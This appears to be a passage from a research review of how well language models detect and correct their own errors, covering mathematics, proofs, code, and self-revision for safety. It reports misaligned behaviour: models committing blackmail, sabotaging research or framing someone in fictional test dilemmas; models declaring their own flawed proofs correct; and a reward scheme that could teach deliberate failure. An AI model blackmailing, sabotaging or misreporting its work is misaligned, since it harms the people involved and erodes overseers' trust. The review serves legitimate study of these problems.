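The table gives averages per document. The last column is the F1 score, which combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its reported problems that were planted errors.

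| Review | Planted errors found, out of 5 | Other problems reported | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, document only | 1.4 | 3.1 | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 1.4 | 4.2 | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, document and original request | 1.1 | 3.2 | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 1.1 | 4.4 | 21.7% |

The fresh session beat a second review in the same session by a statistically significant 6.9 points, but it didn't reliably beat a single review in the same session. The fresh session and the single review found the same number of planted errors, and the main difference was that the fresh session reported fewer other problems. Some of those other problems may have been real mistakes that Claude made when writing the documents.

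The first version of the paper claimed more, but Song withdrew some of its claims after rechecking the records. In the first run, the fresh session scored 37.2%, against 25.7% for one review in the same session and 18.7% for a second. In the second run, a single same-session review came out ahead, and in the third, the fresh session and the repeated review were level. Song also excluded one of the single-review runs because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files, so they might not have been the model's unedited output. Including that run would have made all three advantages significant.

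Language also complicates the comparison. The model reviewed the Korean documents in Korean in the original session but in English in the fresh ones. English may have helped it reason, but it may also have lowered the scores of those reviews, because the scoring program matched findings to Korean descriptions.

The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and a fresh session is mainly useful when someone wants a second review. The benefit is smaller than Tsui's results might suggest, possibly because an explicit request for a review already has some of the same effect as "Wait", so moving the text to another session adds little.

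All four kinds of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors on average. The matching program was crude and may have overlooked some correct findings, but if the figure is even roughly right, detecting errors was a serious weakness in one of the strongest models of early 2026.

Song's own paper, which Claude helped draft, is an example with naturally occurring errors. A review in a fresh session found 15 errors, including figures in the abstract that disagreed with the tables. Another session then found invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 references, none of which the earlier review had questioned. Nobody ran a same-session review for comparison, so the example shows only that one fresh-session review can miss serious errors.

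The paper credited Tsui with blind spots of 45.2% and 79.2%, but a later check removed both figures because Tsui's paper doesn't print them. Both can be calculated from the average accuracies for the trivial questions and the school mathematics. But the accompanying claim that the blind spot grows with difficulty fails on the hardest problems, where the same calculation gives 68%.

### Finding errors without fixing them

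*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured error detection and correction separately in three older models. The models that noticed the most errors did not correct the most, which suggests that detection is not the only obstacle. Each model attempted 500 of the harder problems from a school mathematics collection. For each wrong solution, Li asked the model in one prompt whether the solution was correct, and in another to check it and correct any errors.

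| Model | Right at first | Wrong solutions | Judged to be wrong | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo judged 82% of its wrong solutions to be wrong but corrected only 27%, so it repaired at most a third of the errors it detected. Claude 3 Haiku detected 10% and corrected 29%, so it corrected at least a fifth of the errors it hadn't detected. That share is u in the formula for the recovery rate. It is well above zero here because a model asked to check its work may solve the problem again and get the right answer without detecting the original mistake.

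Li's test includes only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100% on detection. Without GPT-3.5 Turbo's false-alarm rate on correct solutions, we can't tell whether it recognized errors or tended to call any solution wrong.

Li also gave each model a hint about where the error was, taken from the model's own attempt to locate it. The share of errors corrected fell to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12.8% for Claude 3 Haiku. Li writes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat's corrections rose from 5 to 8. A bad hint can send a model to the wrong step, so these results are weak evidence about the value of an accurate hint.

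Li's main claim is that the strongest model corrects the smallest share of its errors, which Li calls the accuracy-correction paradox. Li proposes that strong models make few arithmetic mistakes, so most of their errors are misreadings of the problem or faulty logic, which are harder to correct. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors were miscalculations, compared with 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's.

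The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the paradox is weak. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors and corrected 5. With three more corrections, it would have matched GPT-3.5 Turbo. The pattern was reversed on the logic formulas that Stav and colleagues used. Gemini Pro fixed all of its few errors, while Mistral Large, which was much weaker on that task, fixed half.

Each model in Li's test faced a different set of errors, so the paradox would not mean that stronger models are worse at repairing them. In Tsui's harder mathematics problems, every model faced the same errors. When those errors were in a user's message, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 18% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 78%. Stronger models probably repair any given error more often, even if they correct a smaller share of their own.

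### Repeating the failure on a second attempt

A model may repeat a mistake even after an outside warning, as Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) found in *Illusions of reflection*, using a task with many possible answers. They asked eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test of trick questions. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

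A valid question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it couldn't be copied from a published test. The models had to invent questions in half of the sessions and find existing trick questions in the other half. Three models judged each question and rejected it if any one of them found a fault. After each rejection, the model that submitted the question had to explain the failure and write advice for itself before trying again.

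The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. But when a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first 85.4% of the time. Weatherhead and colleagues estimate that chance alone would have produced 74.7%, about 11 points less, because a few kinds of failure, especially copying, were so common. The 85.4% covers only second attempts that failed, so the share of all revisions that repeated the fault is lower.

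The paper attributes most of the improvement to having another try, and the pass rates partly support this. When models had to invent questions, about 13% of the replacements were valid, compared with 17% of first attempts, so reflection seems to have added nothing. When models searched for existing questions, the valid share rose from 29% of first attempts to 44% of replacements, so something about the second round helped. It may not have been the reflection, since simply asking for replacements worked about as well as two of the three kinds of self-written advice.

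In one session, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that double in area every day. Its reasoning mentioned the rule against copying but wrongly stated that the riddle wasn't part of the test. After the judges rejected the riddle, the model defended it on the same grounds and submitted it again. Weatherhead and colleagues note that models can list the test's original questions when asked, so o4-mini probably had the knowledge it needed to find the fault. It didn't check the riddle against those questions, even after being told that the riddle had failed.

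## Proofs, code and trained revisers that correct real errors

A model like o4-mini, which resubmitted its riddle without checking it, might do better if it were trained to revise or if a separate step checked each draft. Researchers have tried both in mathematics and programming, where they can tell whether a revision is correct, and the results are the best evidence that models can make substantive corrections.

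Much of this work responds to a negative result. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models review their answers without outside help, and accuracy fell on almost every test. GPT-4's score on school mathematics dropped from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds. Earlier studies had reported gains, but some had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. The models tested are long out of date, and newer ones have improved their answers to logic formulas unaided. But the study's two controls, hiding the right answers and comparing revision with the same number of fresh attempts, are still worth applying.

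### Training a model to revise

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that training Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of correction mostly taught it to leave its drafts unchanged.

They made the examples in two ways. For STaR, they had the model solve many competition mathematics problems and revise its solutions, then kept the revisions that turned a wrong answer into a right one. For Pair-SFT, they paired a wrong solution with a separate correct solution to the same problem. They also made a version of each set that included pairs in which both drafts were correct, to discourage the model from making correct drafts wrong.

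The table shows the results on 500 test problems, along with those of SCoRe, the method they developed afterwards. Figures are percentages of the 500 problems.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, right drafts added | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
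| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, right drafts added | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

After Pair-SFT with correct drafts added to the training data, the model's second attempt never changed whether an answer was correct. Copying the draft is a reasonable strategy if a model can't identify its wrong drafts and many of its training examples call for no change.

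Kumar and colleagues also measured the size of the edits, dividing the edit distance between the two attempts by their combined length. The untrained model sometimes rewrote large parts of its solution. The models trained on examples often made no edits, though the Pair-SFT model edited slightly more than the STaR model.

A small edit can be a substantive correction. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained with SCoRe has to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first multiplies the numbers to get 192 and gives the remainder as 1. On the second attempt, it replaces the 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7, and correctly gets 3.

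The examples had another weakness, which also affects tests with planted errors. They contained the mistakes the model had made before training. As training continued, the Pair-SFT model got better at correcting a fixed set of drafts from before training and worse at correcting its new ones.

Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model practises on its current drafts. But when Kumar and colleagues rewarded the model for a correct second attempt, both attempts improved and the gap between them didn't grow. A model can earn the same reward by fixing a flawed draft or by writing its best answer first and then repeating it.

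SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for a right second attempt, while a strong penalty holds its first attempts close to those of the original model. Since the first draft can't improve much, the model has to gain its reward by changing it. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. If α is 2, correcting a wrong answer earns 2 extra points, changing a right answer to a wrong one loses 2 points, and repeating a right answer earns no bonus.

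Taken literally, this scoring gives 3 points in total for a wrong draft followed by a right one and only 2 for two right drafts, so a model might learn to fail on purpose the first time. That doesn't seem to have happened. First attempts were right 60.0% of the time both with and without the bonus, and the bonus raised accuracy on second attempts from 62.6% to 64.4%. Skipping the first stage also lowered second-attempt accuracy, to 61.4%.

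On mathematics, SCoRe mainly taught the model when to keep an answer. Before training, accuracy fell 11.2 points from the first attempt to the second. After training, it rose 4.4 points. The table shows that 14.4 points of this 15.6-point improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The share of right answers that the model made wrong fell from 30% to about 2%, while the share of wrong answers it corrected rose from about 10% to 14.5%.

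Training taught a model to repair more of its own code. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming problems and tested it on another, HumanEval, without showing it the tests its programs had to pass. After training, second attempts raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%. The model repaired 15.2% of all the programs and broke 3.0%, compared with 7.9% and 4.9% before training. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so repairs rose from 13 to 25. Passing tests is also a narrow measure of correctness, since repeated revision can add security flaws that the tests don't cover.

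SCoRe's model revises without outside help, so this is self-revision, but training it required thousands of problems with answers a program could check. The experiments also covered only one round of revision.

### Proofs that models draft, check and revise

Proofs are harder to check because an argument can reach a true conclusion through an invalid step. Developers of proof-writing systems therefore have a model check the whole argument, usually as a separate task from writing it.

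Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used prompts alone to get a model to correct its own solutions. The model writes a solution and makes one attempt to improve it. The same model then grades the solution, with instructions to be strict, check every step and fix nothing. It writes a report that separates critical errors from gaps in the justification, and an optional check removes mistaken complaints. The model revises its solution using the report, and the cycle repeats. The system accepts a solution only if it passes the grading step five times.

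Huang and Yang's system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 in every role. MathArena, which evaluates models on new contests, separately had the same models write 32 solutions to each problem and choose the best. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. MathArena later ran Huang and Yang's system on a university contest, where it scored 94.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

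Correction may not account for all of these large gains. Gemini could use up to 32,768 reasoning tokens per request and almost always ran out while writing its first solution. In the next request, it could finish the proof as well as find mistakes in it. Huang and Yang also ran the whole procedure several times, and their comparison with 32 samples didn't control for compute.

A model grades a proof much less accurately when it writes and assesses the proof in one go. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that their model tended to declare such proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws, so they trained it to assess proofs honestly.

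Shao and colleagues began with proofs that mathematicians had scored 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor faults) or 0 (fatally flawed), and trained a verifier to predict the scores. But a verifier can give a bad proof the right score while reporting faults that aren't there, so they trained a second model to check whether the reported faults were real.

They then rewarded the proof writer for both its proof and its assessment of that proof:

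reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

The assessment scores well only if it predicts the verifier's score and describes real faults. A writer that produces a worthless proof and admits it, with an accurate account of the faults, earns 0.24. If it claims that the proof is perfect, it earns nothing. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns the full 1. Unlike a model trained on its own approval, this one learned from scoring that began with expert judgements. (In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the experts, and Shao and colleagues report that spot checks agreed well with expert opinion.)

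In a test of revision, the trained model wrote up to eight successive drafts for each of 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 Olympiad. The final proofs scored substantially higher as the limit on drafts rose from one to eight. The test compares revisions directly with first drafts, but the verifier scored the proofs, and the model had been trained to satisfy that verifier.

Mathematicians did grade the contest results, which came from a search that used much more compute. The system started with 64 proofs of each problem and checked each one 64 times. It kept the best, revised them using the reported faults and repeated this for up to 16 rounds. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university contest on which the best human scored 90. The proofs were nearly all sound, but the search combined revision with a lot of selection, so the score doesn't show how much revision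 contributed.

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating substantive corrections from surface edits. It describes Aletheia, a system with a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all built on Google's Gemini models. The system sends a candidate solution that needs only minor fixes to the reviser, according to Google DeepMind (2026), and can also report that it has failed.

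Feng and colleagues separated the verifier from the generator because when they showed a model the finished solution without the reasoning behind it, the model recognized flaws it had missed before. They suggest that the long reasoning can make a wrong answer seem better supported than it is, or that training encourages models to bluff. The first explanation would also help explain why reasoning models mostly confirm their first answers when they reflect on them.

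Aletheia scored 93% on 30 Olympiad-level problems. Gemini Deep Think, which explores many ideas in parallel, scored lower with the same underlying model at every level of computing power tested. Deep Think also attempted 13 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that Aletheia had answered correctly. It solved 8, using about twice as much computing power per problem as Aletheia.

The 8 out of 13 result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Feng and colleagues chose problems that Aletheia had already solved. A second run of Aletheia might also have missed some. When they ran it twice on ten research problems, with a different Gemini model each time, experts accepted four solutions from one run and five from the other, but only three problems had accepted solutions in both. The Olympiad comparison is fairer because nobody chose the problems based on which system had solved them.

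Aletheia's verifier also accepted many flawed solutions. Of 700 Erdős problems listed as open, the system returned 212 solutions as potentially correct. Mathematicians could give a clear verdict on 200 of these, and 137 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid but answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often a trivial one. Only the remaining 13 correctly answered the question he intended. A newer Gemini model did better on other problems, but revising a proof until it passes a model's check doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

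A stricter verifier can do better. *QED* (2026) describes a system that also keeps the proof writer and the verifier apart, so that they don't share circular reasoning. Running on GPT-5.5, its verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs for research problems, and experts agreed with all 17. With so few accepted proofs, the true error rate among them could still be as high as about 16%. The result also doesn't show how many good proofs the verifier rejected.

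Developers have since added longer memories to these systems. *Turing Agent* (November 2026) describes several that keep a record of established claims, failed attempts and unresolved difficulties. Two of them, Danus and Ansatz, still rely on a language model's review to decide which claims to keep. A wrong claim that passes review could appear in many later proofs.

### Error reports from programs

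A program can check some kinds of work more reliably than a model can, and its error messages can guide the model's revision. Guided revision of this kind tests whether the model can repair errors, not whether it can detect them.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CCTU*, gave nine models 200 tasks that required calling software tools under strict rules, such as a limit on the number of calls or a required format for the reply. A program checked every step. When a model broke a rule, it received a detailed explanation and could try again.

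Claude Opus 4.6 repaired 65.4% of its violations, the highest share, while OpenAI's o3 repaired 18.6%. Exact feedback about what was wrong was evidently not enough for most models, though some violations left little room for repair. For instance, the task ended automatically when a model used up its permitted rounds.

Good first attempts and good repairs didn't go together. In reasoning mode, GPT-5.2 finished 18.2% of the tasks without breaking a rule and Claude finished 14.8%. Including tasks in which the model broke a rule and then corrected the mistake, GPT-5.2 reached 24.5% and Claude reached 34.2%, more than double its rate without repairs. But while correcting one value in a tool call, Claude occasionally changed others that had been right.

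A program that checks formal proofs can prevent that kind of damage. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, rejects any invalid step with an error message. In *Fix, Not Just Resample*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had one small model propose steps and a second model repair the rejected ones using Lean's messages. With eight proposals at each point in the proof, allowing one repair per rejected step raised the share of theorems proved from 34.8% to 38.7%. The system failed to prove six theorems it had proved without repairs, but only because the repairs used up the ten minutes allowed.

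The repairs were mostly small fixes rather than new arguments. One repair attempt per step turned 6.2% of nearly 90,000 rejected steps into valid ones. The rate was 14.6% for steps that had made no progress and 1.8% for type mismatches, in which a step supplies the wrong kind of mathematical object. Deng and colleagues explain that a small edit can fix the first kind of failure, while the second usually requires a different strategy. Second and third attempts added little. The repairs that succeeded are still substantive corrections, since Lean accepts a step only if it is valid.

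Most fields have nothing like Lean, so researchers have to check a model's work against answers written by people, which can be wrong. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a test of research calculations in theoretical physics, the researchers at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers as mistakes. When they consulted the experts who had set the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and Astra's answers were right. Astra wasn't revising anything, but in a study of revision, a faulty answer key can make a real correction look like a right answer made wrong.

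### Revising compared with trying again

In nearly all the successes above, the model had a checkable target and either a separate checking step or training on checked outcomes. But revision takes extra computation, and the model might have done as well by spending the same amount on fresh attempts.

Small models without special training do better with fresh attempts than with revision. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. It compared revision with solving each problem several times and taking the most common answer, using the same total number of generated tokens, including critiques. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and a version of another method that forces the model to reflect and retry scored 3.6 to 10.1 points lower than taking the most common answer.

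Mirzaei also tested selection separately by having models choose the best of eight answers and comparing their choice with a vote among the same eight. The vote beat the 1.5-billion-parameter model's choice by 8.0 and 11.3 points on the two sets, but beat the 7-billion-parameter model's by only 2.0 and 1.3. Larger models nearly matched voting when they chose an answer, but not when they rewrote one. Mirzaei didn't test frontier models, and voting works only when answers are short enough to match, whereas two valid proofs may have hardly a sentence in common.

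Training can reverse the result. Kumar and colleagues used SCoRe to train a model to revise its solutions, then compared a vote among 32 fresh solutions with a vote among 16 fresh solutions and one revision of each. The first vote raised accuracy by 7.4 points over a single attempt, and the second raised it by 10.5. Both used the same kind of vote among 32 solutions, so the extra 3.1 points came from revising.

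*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) made the comparison with stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 57 Olympiad-level problems. Each model could use up to 1.6 million tokens per problem, either in one long run of critique and revision or in several shorter runs that each started from scratch.

Suppose a model has a probability q of solving a problem in one block of 200,000 tokens, and each further block is no better or worse than a new start. Its chance of success after K blocks is

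1 − (1 − q)^K

With q = 0.2 and eight blocks, the chance of success is 83%, whether the model keeps revising or starts again each time. The GPT models' results followed this curve closely. Their long runs improved on their short ones only about as much as fresh attempts would have.

Claude Opus 4.8 didn't fit the curve as well. To find out why, Hasan and colleagues gave the models a correct strategy in 25 words or fewer and measured how long they took to turn it into a proof. GPT-5.5 finished within one block in 162 of 171 runs, but Claude often benefited from more blocks. Accounting for this reduced the error in predicting Claude's long runs from 7.2 to 2.9 solved runs out of 171. So Claude could lose a good idea by starting again before it had finished working it out. Supplying the missing steps is a substantive correction, though it takes a different skill from finding a false step.

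In this study, a set of fresh attempts counts as correct if any one of them is correct. A user would still need a good verifier to work out which one.

In formal proofs, Lean can pick out correct attempts without error, yet revising attempts still proves more theorems than only generating new ones. When Deng and colleagues gave both methods the same time per theorem, repair proved more theorems at almost every time limit, with an advantage of 2.8 percentage points at ten minutes and eight proposals per step. Part of that advantage may come from the repair model being larger than the model that proposed the steps. *OProver* (2026) avoids this difference by using the same trained model to write and revise. With the total number of tries held fixed, the model generally proved more theorems as it used more of them to revise with Lean's feedback, up to 16 rounds per proof. On the hardest set of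 problems, about eight rounds worked best, because more rounds left too few tries for starting new proofs.

How much a fresh start helps also depends on the draft. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) took ten wrong proofs of one theorem and revised each in five separate runs of up to 32 rounds. Revision usually fixed some of the proofs within a few rounds but almost never fixed others. The starting proof affected the outcome more than chance variation between runs did. A model that could recognize a hopeless draft would save most of the rounds spent revising it by starting over.

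## Self-revision as a safety measure

Developers have asked models to revise drafts that are dangerous, insulting or biased. If this works, a model could remove the harm from its own replies without a person having to read them. Researchers can run a program or check a proof to find out whether a revision fixed it, but most kinds of harm have no such test.

### Harmful replies turned into training examples

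Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was using self-revision for this purpose in 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless model without asking people to label harmful outputs. They started from a model that they had trained only to be helpful, and had it correct its own replies:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to draw out a harmful reply.
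2. A fixed request tells the model to identify ways in which its reply is harmful, and the model writes a critique.
3. Another fixed request tells the model to rewrite the reply without the harm.
4. Steps 2 and 3 run four times, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. This list is the "constitution".
5. The researchers train a new model on the revised replies, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

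They used about 183,000 harmful prompts, most of them written by a model. One prompt in the paper asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The model's first reply recommends going when the store is busy and taking small items. It then went through four rounds of critique and revision:

| Round | What the critique claimed | What the revision changed | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
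| 1 | The reply gives practical advice on committing a crime | Advice against stealing and a mention of food banks replace the tips | Macrostructure |
| 2 | The reply is "perfect" | "Against the law" becomes "illegal", with little else altered | Surface |
| 3 | The reply should say that theft is illegal (it already did) | A stronger warning says that theft harms the thief and others | Microstructure |
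| 4 | Talk of illegality may be too intense for young children (nobody had mentioned children) | The statement that theft is illegal disappears | Microstructure |

The first revision made nearly all the useful changes. Two of the later critiques were wrong about the conversation, and the last revision dropped a true and relevant warning. Bai and colleagues similarly report that, across their samples, the first revision usually removed most of the harm, later ones made minor improvements, and the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated.

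Bai and colleagues scored the replies with reward models fitted to human comparisons. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while helpfulness scores fell. Part of that fall is intended, because a reply that refuses to explain how to shoplift is less helpful to the person asking, but the scores don't show whether the revisions also removed useful content. Bai and colleagues also warn that high scores from these reward models are less reliable, so the gains from later revisions may be smaller than they look.

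Large models scored about the same whether or not they wrote a critique before revising, while smaller models generally scored better with one. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, though an inaccurate critique could mislead a reader about why the reply changed.

The revisions could succeed without accurate critiques because the request already specified what kind of flaw to remove. The prompts also came from attempts to provoke harm, so p in the accuracy formula (here the share of first drafts that are already acceptable) was low, and revision had few good drafts to spoil. A product that revised every reply this way would mostly be revising harmless ones, and the experiment doesn't show how many of those it would make worse.

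The revisions became training examples for a model that answers without a revision step. Crowdworkers who compared the models found it less harmful than the purely helpful model, but more harmful than a model trained on human judgements of harm. A bad revision is less risky in a training set than in a live product, where it would go straight to a user. In training, it is one poor example among many, and developers can test the trained model before releasing it.

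### A rewriting step in newer training

Anthropic still uses revision to prepare training examples, and its later work measured how much one rewriting step contributed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

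Researchers trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. For each example, they told Claude to write a reply that followed Anthropic's constitution, which was by then much longer. A new instance of Claude then received the conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrote the reply to fit that section better. The new instance had a detailed standard to apply, but nobody told it what was wrong with the draft.

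Training on the rewritten replies reduced the misbehaviour rate to about 1%. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%, so the first drafts were of little use as training examples, even though the model that wrote them was also given part of the constitution.

This is strong evidence that the rewriting changed something important, but Kutasov and colleagues measured the effect of training on the examples and did not classify the edits. In another of their experiments, examples in which the model only declined to misbehave reduced the rate to 15%, while examples that also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. The rewriting may have worked similarly, by improving the reasons for advice that stayed much the same. Such an edit would count as a microstructure change.

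Kutasov and colleagues did not compare the revised replies with second replies written from scratch, which might have been just as good. They expect that newer models could draft and rewrite in one step. Their tests cover particular scenarios, and they say that a score of zero does not guarantee safety elsewhere.

### What an instruction to be less biased changes inside a model

A less harmful reply doesn't show whether the model has recognized the harm, so Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) examined the model's internal activity in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*. They argue that instructions to be less biased or toxic are superficial because they change the output much more than the internal representations.

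A version of Mistral with 7 billion parameters and no safety training chose pronouns for people in various jobs, answered questions that invite stereotypes, and continued passages from a collection that tends to provoke toxic text. In the multiple-choice tasks, the instruction helped most in the first round, when it apparently came with the question and there was no draft to revise, so those gains aren't evidence about revision. In the continuation task, however, toxicity kept falling over several rounds of rewriting.

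As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. To measure toxicity in the hidden states, Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate toxic comments from harmless ones, and it was 91% accurate. The classifier's weights define a direction, and the cosine of the angle between that direction and a hidden state measures how closely the two align. To measure bias, they used the hidden states of ten biased statements instead of the classifier.

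Liu and colleagues measured toxicity in the later layers on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better. The worst score was about 1.03 and the best was 0.98, and they take this small gap as a sign that the improvement is superficial.

The gap is hard to interpret, though. A cosine normally runs from −1 to 1, so the figures are presumably one minus the cosine, and a value of 1 means that the hidden state and the direction are unrelated. Mistral's hidden states contain 4,096 numbers each. Between random directions in a space that large, cosines typically stray from zero by only about 0.016, so a shift of 0.05 may not be small at all. (Hidden states aren't random, so this gives only a rough sense of scale.)

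Two other results complicate the paper's conclusion. When the instruction included the right answer, the model answered every question correctly, yet the measure still indicated bias in its hidden states. The measure may partly be detecting the subject of the question, since a model has to represent a stereotype to avoid it. Even small differences in the measure also predicted, with 88% to 98% accuracy, whether one instruction would correct an answer that another had left wrong.

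The rewritten passages are easier to interpret. One was about the footballer Hope Solo's suspension for calling the Swedish team "a bunch of cowards". The model's revision kept the insult and added that many people had found it toxic and that Solo had apologized. Liu and colleagues found that the model revised 87% of 300 passages in a similar way. It tended to add harmless text and often repeated the toxic phrase.

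Keeping the phrase is defensible in this example because it is a quotation and the reason for the suspension. But the revision also added a factual claim about an apology, for which the draft gave no basis. The added sentences may lower the toxicity score for the whole passage even if the original sentence is unchanged.

Later work has mostly built on this result. *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (2024) asks why the instructions work if their effect is superficial. *Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) describes one proposed answer, that the instructions reduce the model's uncertainty. It also examines external feedback and argues that a model with an innate ability to correct itself would prioritize moral signals over immoral ones. No one seems to have published a repeat of the original measurement on a frontier model, so the claim about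 internal representations rests mainly on one small, old model.

### Secure code that became less secure

Security flaws in code are a harder test, because a program can run correctly and still let an attacker in. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten C and Java programs that experts and scanning tools had found free of security flaws. They had GPT-4o revise each program ten times in a row with each of four kinds of prompt, producing 400 revised programs. Nobody reviewed or corrected the code between rounds, but the researchers checked the result of each round for flaws with scanning tools and by hand.

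The average program had 2.1 flaws in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven, and 6.2 in the last three. Shukla and colleagues also report a 37.6% rise in critical flaws after five rounds. That rise can't be relative to the original code, because the original code had no critical flaws.

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 24 Python and Java programs. After ten rounds of revision by GPT-4o, 43.7% of them had more flaws than at the start, as measured by a scanner. The table compares the two studies by prompt.

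| What the prompt asked for | Distinct flaws in Shukla's study (critical) | Programs with more flaws in Chen's study |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 (29) | 52.8% |
| Better performance | 124 (37) | 38.2% |
| Improvement, with no details | 67 (14) | 44.5% |
| Better security | 38 (7) | 28.6% |

(The four percentages in the last column average 41.0%, slightly below the reported total.)

The vague prompt is closest to an ordinary request for self-revision. In one case, it led GPT-4o to simplify a database query by removing the protection against injected commands. By the fourth round, the program built queries by joining pieces of text, a well-known flaw that lets attackers insert their own commands.

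Asking GPT-4o to make code more secure helped but didn't prevent new flaws. The model sometimes replaced standard encryption functions with its own or added layers of protection that didn't fit together properly. Only 27% of rounds with a security prompt made the code more secure overall.

The design of Shukla and colleagues' experiment makes revision look worse than it would on ordinary drafts. Their programs started with no known flaws, so the first revision had nothing to repair. The experiment is a good test of whether revision introduces flaws, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can fix insecure code. Requests for new features also make flaws more likely because they add code.

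Chen and colleagues also tested three newer models, counting only serious flaws. These increased in 10.5% of programs with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. The average number of serious flaws per program hardly changed. These rates aren't comparable with GPT-4o's 43.7%, which includes minor flaws. They also tested GPT-5-Nano with the Self-Refine loop, and serious flaws increased in 11.5% of programs with or without it.

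A test of self-revision is fairer when the model writes the first draft and some drafts are insecure. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, tested Self-Refine this way on 73 Python tasks. They used another model to judge whether each program worked and whether it was secure.

| Model | Works | Secure | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
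| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 96.3% to 89.5% | 54.3% to 72.6% | 52.5% to 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.6% to 58.0% | 42.0% to 55.3% | 34.7% to 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 72.6% to 71.2% | 47.9% to 49.3% | 31.5% to 31.5% |

DeepSeek's gain shows that a model can make its own code more secure without outside feedback, although doing so took 18 times as much output. The larger Qwen model also produced more secure programs, but it broke so many that fewer were usable. On two other sets of tasks, Self-Refine changed the share of working, secure programs by at most about one percentage point for any model. The judge also isn't very precise, since it agreed with two human experts on 74% and 72% of programs, while the experts agreed with each other on only 66%.

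### The argument for relying on self-revision

Suppose that a developer has a model revise every draft before a user sees it, and treats this as a safeguard. The developer is relying on four premises:

1. The model can detect the flaw.
2. If it detects the flaw, it repairs it.
3. The repair doesn't break anything else.
4. The revision doesn't merely hide the flaw from a reader.

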